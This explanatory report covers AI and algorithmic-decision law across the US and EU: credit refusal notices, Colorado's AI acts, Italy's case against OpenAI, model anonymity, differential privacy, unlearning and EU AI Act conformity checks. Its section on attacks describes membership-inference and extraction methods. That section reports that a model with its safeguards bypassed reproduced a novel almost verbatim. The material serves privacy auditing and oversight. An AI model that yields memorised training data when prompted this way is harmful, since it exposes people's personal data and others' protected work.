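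Complaints have continued since the change. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. Some people reported that their score had fallen sharply under the new system although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed, and SCHUFA did not always give a concrete reason when they asked. People who seek advice are more likely to have had a problem, so these cases cannot show how common such drops are.

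## Reasons for refusals in US law and Colorado's repealed AI Act

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so applicants don't have to prove that a score was decisive, which claimants in Germany and Austria have had to do under the GDPR. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that extended a similar duty to jobs, housing, health care and other fields, and added a duty to prevent discrimination. It replaced that law two years later without having enforced it.

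### What a refusal notice must contain

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to receive them. The CFPB's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

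A lender can lawfully refuse an applicant without explaining how or why a factor counted against them. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that two years was too short or how many years would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation, of the kind the European court suggested, would give the applicant more to act on.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose this, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score. It may have to add a fifth if the number of recent credit checks was a key factor. These factors explain the credit agency's score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy Regulation B. A lender that refuses somebody because the report shows overdue debts must give that as the reason.

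### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), told lenders not to use a model so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told them to tick a reason on its sample form only if it accurately described why they had refused.

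The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents during its review.

Withdrawing the circulars, which only interpreted Regulation B, had a limited effect on lenders' obligations. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and contains no exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot work out which factors mattered cannot comply. But lenders no longer have a plain official statement of this, and the agency that withdrew it also supervises many of them.

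### How the comparison changes the reasons

To find the reasons for a model's decision, a lender can use feature attribution, which divides the model's output into the contributions of its separate inputs. The invented formula from the European credit case shows how this works:

score = 40 + 3 × years at address + 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments

The applicant had lived at their address for two years, had an income of €3,000 and had missed one payment, so they scored 37, below the pass mark of 50. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between this applicant's value and the value the lender compares it with. If the lender uses an average applicant with five years at their address, the address contributes 3 × (2 − 5) = −9 points.

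| Average of the comparison group | Group's score | Address | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: 5 years, €2,500, 0.2 missed payments | 57 | −9 | +1 | −12 |
| All approved applicants: 8 years, €2,500, 0.1 missed payments | 67.5 | −18 | +1 | −13.5 |
| Applicants who barely passed: 6 years, €2,500, 0.8 missed payments | 51 | −12 | +1 | −3 |

In each row, the contributions add up to the difference between the group's score and 37. The main reason for the refusal is the missed payment if the lender uses the group of all applicants, and the short time at the address if it uses either of the other groups.

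The commentary does not require any one method, but it names two acceptable comparisons, one with all applicants and one with applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above" the pass mark. In this example the two methods give different main reasons, and the lender may use either. The commentary does not mention a comparison with all approved applicants, so a lender could use that method only if its results were substantially similar to those of a named method.

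The choice of comparison group has little effect in a model with three inputs, since a letter would probably list both the address and the missed payment. But in a model with 200 inputs, changing the group can push a factor out of the top four, and the applicant may then never learn that it counted against them.

The fact that matters most to the applicant can also contribute only a little to the score. The missed payment lowered the applicant's score by only three points compared with people who barely passed, because most of them had missed a payment too. But removing it would reverse the decision, so an applicant whose letter gives only "length of residence" might not learn of a mistake they could have corrected.

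Attribution becomes less certain when inputs interact. Suppose the formula also deducts ten points from anyone with both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. The lender compares the applicant with somebody who has five years at their address and no missed payments. If the lender starts from that person's values and changes the years at the address to the applicant's first, the address accounts for 9 points and the missed payment for 25. If it changes the missed payment first, the address accounts for 19 and the missed payment for 15. The Shapley value from game theory, a common solution, averages over every possible order and gives 14 and 20. This treats the inputs evenly, but a different rule for sharing the ten points would describe the model just as correctly.

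An auditor can therefore check whether a lender's letters follow from its chosen method, but usually not whether they give the one true reason. The first check requires the model, the applicant's data and the comparison group's averages.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. It required the companies that developed or deployed them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate treatment and unlawful disparate impact. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's risk of discrimination every year and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general.

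The act would have let a deployer write this assessment itself, and it did not specify how to measure discrimination or set a limit on it. New York City's law is stricter in requiring an independent auditor and a set calculation. But Colorado's act would have applied to far more kinds of decision, and a company that found discrimination could not have complied merely by publishing the figures.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite reservations, and legislators later delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including a claim that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

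The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, reports the department's argument that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it both compelled developers to discriminate by protected characteristics and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. The CFPB made a related argument when it removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

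No court has ruled on these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May.

### What the new act dropped and kept

| | 2024 act | Senate Bill 26-189 |
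|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
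| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments | Evidence of compliance, for three years |

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and repeals the 2024 act on the same day, so the 2024 act appears to have formally come into force on 30 June. This made little practical difference because, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer.

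After an adverse decision, a person can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can have false data corrected, but not a score or an opinion. If they ask for human review, the Colorado General Assembly requires that the reviewer be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

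The statute does not expressly require the company to explain its decision. A landlord could apparently write that a screening tool had rated the applicant high risk and that staff had relied on the rating, without explaining the rating itself. The attorney general's draft rules of August would require the company to give its principal reasons, and citing internal policies alone would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A lender's federal notice can also serve as its Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires.

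A company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. Unlike EU law, the act does not provide for an authority or court to review trade secret claims.

The records a company keeps may include version numbers and logs of changes, which would help an auditor rerun the system that made a particular decision. But the records don't have to show outcomes by group, so the attorney general could find that every notice complied with the law and still not know whether a system rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones.

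### The case for and against the change

The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. One argument for it is that it is broader than the old act in some respects. The law firm Goodwin says in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* that the new law covers banks and credit unions, which the 2024 act had exempted, and that it probably also applies to systems with less influence on a decision. Goodwin also expects companies to keep testing. Developers and deployers remain liable under existing discrimination law in proportion to their fault, and they generally cannot shift that liability to each other by contract.

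In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, criticizes legislators for removing many of the act's important safety and testing requirements. It adds that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue companies that violate the act.

Both are partly right about exemptions. Lenders have lost their exemption, but the act largely exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. It also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on discrimination by insurers' models.

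EPIC has the stronger argument on testing. Liability encourages a company to test only if it expects a claim, and the act's required notices need not include any group figures that could support one. A company might also avoid testing because a bad result could help someone sue it, which is one reason New York employers may have withheld their audits. But companies would have done the yearly assessments themselves, so nobody can say how much discrimination the assessments would have uncovered.

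The state may do little to enforce the act. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 the department must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct violations. The correction period and the reports both end in 2030.

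### When a system influences a decision enough to count

The new act applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of this test.

Suppose a loan officer sees a failing score, reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and refuses the loan. Both versions presume that the score materially influenced the refusal, because the score concerned the applicant, the officer saw it, and the outcome matched it. Under the first version, the lender must show that the score had no more than a trivial effect, for example because the officer recorded a decision before seeing it. Under the second, the lender need only show that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the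 refusal, and had the expertise and authority to decide. The applicant might therefore receive a notice under the first version but not the second.

The attorney general's draft of 6 October uses the second version. Crenshaw welcomed this for the US Chamber of Commerce but criticized the presumption because it also applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds. This is accurate, but the company can rebut the presumption, and only the company has records of how the reviewer decided. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

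As in New York, though, an applicant who is told nothing cannot know whether the company ignored the law or decided that it didn't cover the company's system.

The October draft also requires companies to name their individual data sources and, on request, to disclose a person's final score. The Chamber warns that people could use the scores to work out a company's formula. One score reveals very little about the formula, but the warning is more reasonable if thousands of people pool their scores.

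At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but this promise does not bind him. He must adopt final rules by 1 January. As of early December, there was no report that he had done so.

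### California and Illinois

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act but cover fewer systems. They are part of the state's privacy law, which applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's act has no minimum size and includes non-profits.

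California's rules apply only if the system also makes the decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a decision has human involvement if a reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The loan officer in the example would probably meet this test, so the rules would not apply to that refusal.

The California rules give the people they cover more rights than Coloradans have. Before a business collects their data for an automated decision, it must tell them which categories of data affect the output and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, they can ask for the output and the parameters that produced it. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception to this requirement is for systems that only assess ability for hiring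 or admission and do so without unlawful discrimination. Employers that want to use this exception have a reason to test their systems for bias.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. The amendment has a similar aim to Colorado's 2024 act but doesn't require yearly assessments, so an employer may discover a disparity only when somebody files a complaint.

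### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Proskauer. It also established a task force to contest them in court. The administration followed it with a framework for national legislation in March 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes.

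An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws in general, and an earlier Republican attempt to suspend them for ten years failed. Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed the suspension, although Polis supported it.

The administration's first intervention in court has not led to a ruling on whether a state may require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since repealed the disputed duty, which EPIC thinks may make some or all of the claims moot. But the case is still open, and an order of 27 April by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) appears to give xAI until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, under the 2024 act or its replacement, to ask for an injunction. xAI could therefore challenge the new act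 early in 2027, but the equal protection argument would be much harder to make against a law that mainly requires notices and human review.

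## Italy's case against OpenAI and personal data inside trained models

Privacy law covers the data a company uses to train a model as well as the decisions the model later makes. Training data may describe millions of people who have never dealt with the company. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final decision of its kind in Europe. A court annulled the decision in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

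### From a software fault to a €15 million fine

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, possibly including 440 in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened an inquiry, which soon extended to how OpenAI trained its models. On 30 March it provisionally restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

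The Garante lifted the restriction on 11 April, subject to nine conditions listed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object even if they did not use ChatGPT, correct or delete false information about them, and ask users their age. It also had to run a publicity campaign with content agreed in advance. OpenAI later confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened.

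The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found five breaches.

| Breach | Main evidence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before launch | One assessment first drafted in February 2023 and another with no date | €9 million for the first three breaches together |
| Too little information about training | Privacy policy of 14 March 2023, in English only | |
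| No adequate age checks | No age filter at sign-up, although the service was for people over 13 | |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | OpenAI had notified only the Irish authority | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the required campaign | OpenAI published newspaper notices without agreeing their content | €5.68 million |

The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal bases. OpenAI relied on "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but does require the organisation to weigh its interest against people's rights. The Garante's first finding was only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis by 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis, and referred that question to the Irish authority, along with the issue of ChatGPT's false statements about people.

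OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante answered that OpenAI had offered Europeans a free online service from the first day. On that view, the dates on OpenAI's own documents were enough to establish the breach. None of the five findings depended on what the trained models had memorised.

OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and the legal maximum was 4%. More than a third of the fine was for mishandling a publicity campaign.

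### Why a court annulled the fine

When a company has its main European establishment in one EU country, that country's authority leads any case about data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Three weeks later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment.

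The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered complete. The court in Rome, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), held that the Garante should have referred them all. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's data protection authorities coordinate their work. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that judges should not have to examine the breaches to determine which authority may investigate them. The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal.

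Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says that the case "merely changes hands" and expects the Irish authority to take it up. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they point out that the court never said the Irish authority could punish conduct that ended before it became the lead authority. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the data breach, for instance, passed on 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish subsidiary legally existed. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority may be able to punish OpenAI for failing to report the breach, and other foreign companies could escape pending cases by opening a European office in time.

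In June the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, but it is unclear whether it did. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

The provisional restriction had more practical effect than the fine. Within about a month, OpenAI reported that it had published information about training, created a form for objections and added an age question. Such restrictions remain possible after the ruling, because any national authority may still take urgent provisional measures when a company's lead authority is in another country.

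### When a trained model counts as anonymous

OpenAI told the Garante that its model was strings of numbers, not a database, and that personal data should be considered "dematerialised" once converted into tokens, the units of text a model processes. If that were true of every model, the GDPR would cover the collection of training data but not the trained model.

The Irish authority asked the EDPB this question, and the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities must, according to an EDPB presentation (2025), take "utmost account" of such an opinion in individual cases, though courts may disagree with it.

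The EDPB rejected the idea that trained models are always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though nobody could find a name by reading them. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that somebody could extract the person's data from the model directly
- that somebody could obtain the data by querying the model, even by accident

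The assessment must cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A model that only employees can access may therefore pass even if it would fail once the company published it. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot pass.

A company that claims anonymity has to support the claim. The EDPB advises authorities to ask for:

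- the company's assessment of privacy risks and any advice from its data protection officer
- the sources of the training data, and what the company did to limit the personal data in them
- the attacks it considered and the measures it took against each
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, since a large model trained on little data can more easily memorise it
- reports of tests, with who ran them, when, how and with what results

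If these documents do not show that the measures worked, the authority can find, without extracting anyone's data itself, that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the data concerned. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. How the unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

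| State of the model | User | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | The company that trained it | Authorities judge later use case by case; the earlier breach weighs against a claim of legitimate interest |
| Contains personal data | Another company | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
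| Anonymous | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, though authorities can still punish the training |

The last row gives companies a strong reason to claim anonymity, so the quality of the tests matters. The annulment in Rome also weakens the check in the second row, because a company that buys access to OpenAI's models no longer has a standing Italian decision to take into account.

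### Two ways to attack a model

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients' records, proof that somebody's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

The test works because a model usually predicts its training data better than similar data it was not trained on. An auditor submits a record, measures the model's prediction error and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is low. In stronger versions, the auditor first trains comparison models, some with the record and some without, to learn what error to expect in each case.

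Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a strong membership inference attack on models with up to a billion parameters. It worked, but not well. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its decisions about individual texts varied so much from one training run to the next that they were no better than a coin flip.

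Extraction goes further by getting the model to output the training data itself. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its safeguards bypassed, reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

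Developers have since replaced these models, and a famous novel is easier to memorise than a private person's phone number because it appears online far more often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much personal data such models hold, but it does show that turning text into numbers doesn't necessarily destroy the text. An earlier attack on ChatGPT, which the EDPB cites, had already recovered real people's contact details.

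If a model outputs text that is too long or unusual to have been produced by chance, that is good evidence that the model contains the text. A positive membership test is weaker evidence, because the auditor needs to know how often the test wrongly flags records that were never in the training data. For a finished commercial model, outsiders rarely have a suitable set of such records. One solution is to invent records before training and add a random selection of them to the data, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

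### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

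The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on whether the person took part. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and developers usually set it far below one in a million. They typically achieve the guarantee by capping each example's influence and adding random noise at every training step. The noise tends to make the model less accurate.

The definition also limits every membership test. Let S be the set of models on which an auditor's test answers "this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of that answer is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

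TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and, after rearranging,

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of the people who were in the data and wrongly flags 1% of those who were not. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01) = ln 20, or about 3. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because at that ε no test with a 1% false-positive rate could have a true-positive rate above about 2.7%.

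The auditor must also allow for chance. Suppose the 20% and 1% come from 2,000 training runs, half with the person's record and half without. The test correctly reported the record in 200 of the 1,000 runs that included it and wrongly reported it in ten of the other 1,000. The true rates could plausibly be as low as 17.5% and as high as 1.8%, so the auditor can be confident only that ε is at least about 2.3. Training a large language model 2,000 times would be too expensive for anyone. Auditors can instead plant many records in a single run, but this usually establishes a lower minimum.

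The next table shows what different values of ε allow when δ is zero. The last column is for somebody who initially thinks it 50% likely that a person's record was in the data.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest certainty an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

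An attack can establish a lower bound on ε but not an upper bound. If a test flags 1% of members and 1% of non-members, the formula gives ε ≥ ln 1 = 0, which is true of every model. The test may have been a poor one. Similarly, when assessing anonymity, the EDPB treats resistance to well-known attacks as evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

An attack's average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose a model memorises the records of 50 people out of 100,000. An attack that identifies those 50 with certainty and guesses about everyone else will be right barely more than half the time. The model still fails the EDPB's test, which applies to every person.

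Only a mathematical proof about the training procedure can put an upper limit on ε. The proof assumes that the developer implemented the procedure correctly, which an attack can help check. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained with an ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so it gives much weaker protection to somebody whose address appears in hundreds of sequences.

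No data protection law names an acceptable ε. The EDPB calls on authorities to check whether a company used techniques such as differential privacy, but gives no figure. This is partly because the same ε can mean different things, depending on whether it covers a sentence, a document or everything about a person. The legal test also depends on who can access the model and what they could plausibly do, whereas ε describes the worst case for any attacker, so a model with a large ε might be safe enough inside a locked research facility.

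Without a legal maximum, two authorities can examine the same proof and disagree about whether the remaining risk is "insignificant". A maximum would make audits easier to compare, but some models below it could still expose people whose data appears many times. It could also lead developers to choose whichever unit of protection gives the lowest number.

### Removing one person from a trained model

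The GDPR entitles people to have their data erased on several grounds, for example if an organisation processed it unlawfully or if they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to keep it. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

A trained model has no separate row for each person that can be deleted, as a database might. OpenAI told the Garante that it handles erasure by stopping ChatGPT from returning the data and by filtering the data out of the training of future models. Both measures help the person, but neither removes anything from the existing model. An output filter may also fail against an unexpected prompt, and it offers no protection if somebody obtains the model itself. The EDPB says that an assessment of whether a model is anonymous should consider such direct access.

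The surest remedy is to delete the personal data and retrain the model from scratch, which can cost many millions of euros for a large model. Training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data can reduce the cost, because only one part then needs retraining, but the developer has to plan for this from the beginning and the model may be less accurate.

Researchers have therefore developed methods of "unlearning", which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Their success is hard to verify. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The figure rose to 83% when the models were compressed by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory. An auditor who tested only the uncompressed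 models would have concluded that the unlearning had mostly worked.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has avoided this difficulty by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. It reached similar settlements in 2022 with the owner of a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. The Commission reasoned that companies should not keep what they had built from data they had no right to use, so it did not have to show that the models still contained anyone's data.

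An order to delete a model is easier to check than unlearning, and it removes the profit from the breach. But those companies agreed to the orders in settlements, and their models served narrow purposes. Deleting a general model that millions of people use would do far more damage to customers who had no part in the breach, and a European authority would have to weigh that damage when judging whether the order was proportionate.

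### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, partly to reduce legal uncertainty for companies that train AI on public data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

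The Council's text adds an Article 88bis on using personal data for AI. A company that relies on legitimate interest must now show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The new article would generally treat the use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest that prevails over those rights, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as simplifying the rules on data, privacy and cyber incident reporting. There is a practical case for a clearer rule on training, because authorities have had to judge each company's legitimate interest separately, and OpenAI told the Garante that getting consent from everyone whose data appears online would be difficult.

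Noyb calls the change "digital expropriation". It objects that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, as well as messages they wrote decades ago. Noyb also points out that the GDPR already contains two things the Council's text refers to, people's right to object and companies' duty to organise their compliance. It expects the reform to benefit mainly large American companies, which hold the most data, rather than the European firms it is meant to help.

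That last prediction is plausible but untested. The Italian case better supports the objection about safeguards. The Garante found that non-users had no reason to expect OpenAI to train on their data, and people cannot object to training they do not know about. Even if they find out, an objection made after training may lead only to a filter on the model's outputs.

The Commission's original proposal would also change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. A company running a model might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it, whereas the EDPB's test also considers what other people could extract. If sensitive data remained in a model despite precautions and removing it took disproportionate effort, the Commission would let the company block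 it from outputs instead.

The Commission proposed changing Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions, so that a company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it instead. This would make it easier for a lender to justify refusing applicants automatically.

None of these changes applies until the Parliament and the Council agree on a common text, and they may still alter or drop any of them.

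## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some providers to check their systems before selling them, a process it calls a conformity assessment. EU law has long required such checks of companies that make lifts or medical devices. For a company that sells software to rank job applicants, the assessment covers everything from the choice of training data to a recruiter's ability to override a ranking. The company carries out the assessment itself, and the Act sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness for the software.

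These duties apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes the AI Omnibus made to the Act's text in July.

### Why the software counts as high-risk

Employment is one of the eight areas the Act lists, and it includes systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider states a system's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the classification is normally the same for all of the provider's customers. New York's law, by contrast, can cover one employer but not another that uses the same tool.

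A provider can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as somebody's likely performance at work, as ranking software does.

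A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry, so outsiders will be able to see which exemption a provider claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies. National authorities can still request the full assessment. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission has released draft guidelines on classification, which cover human oversight and systems made of several connected parts.

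### What the provider must do before selling it

| Duty | What it means for the ranking software | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, such as rejecting qualified older applicants, reduce them, and test the software | Which risks are acceptable, and what test results are good enough |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and "sufficiently representative" data, and look for bias and correct it | How representative the data must be, and how much bias may remain |
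| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Record how the software works, how the company tested it and what it found | What the results should be |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the software record events automatically while employers use it | Which events in a ranking matter |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or override a ranking | How to tell whether recruiters really do so |
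| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Keep both at an "appropriate" level for as long as the software is in use | What level is appropriate |

Article 9 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires the provider to test the software against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the software's purpose, but the provider chooses these itself, in advance. If a test showed that the software shortlisted women at 0.70 times the rate for men, a provider that had set a minimum of 0.8 would have to fix the software, but one that had set a minimum of 0.65 could go ahead. An authority could argue that 0.65 was not appropriate, but neither the Act nor EU equality law gives a number to support that argument.

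The word "accuracy" is also imprecise. Suppose the provider tests its software on 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom were suitable. The software shortlists 100 people, of whom 60 were suitable. It has correctly judged 60 suitable and 860 unsuitable people, so it is 92% accurate. A program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. It is more useful to know that the software missed 40 of the 100 suitable people, but even this can hide a difference between groups. If 80 of the suitable applicants were men and 20 were women, the software might have found 52 of the men (65%) and only eight of the women (40%).

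The provider must state the software's accuracy, and the measures it used, in its instructions to employers. Where appropriate, it must also give the software's performance for specific groups. A conscientious provider would publish the 65% and the 40%, but another could argue that the breakdown was not appropriate.

The logs could fill a gap like the one in Barcelona, where nobody recorded which filters analysts had used. However, the Act lists in detail what to log only for certain biometric systems. It also lets providers and employers delete most logs after six months, so the evidence may be gone by the time an applicant complains.

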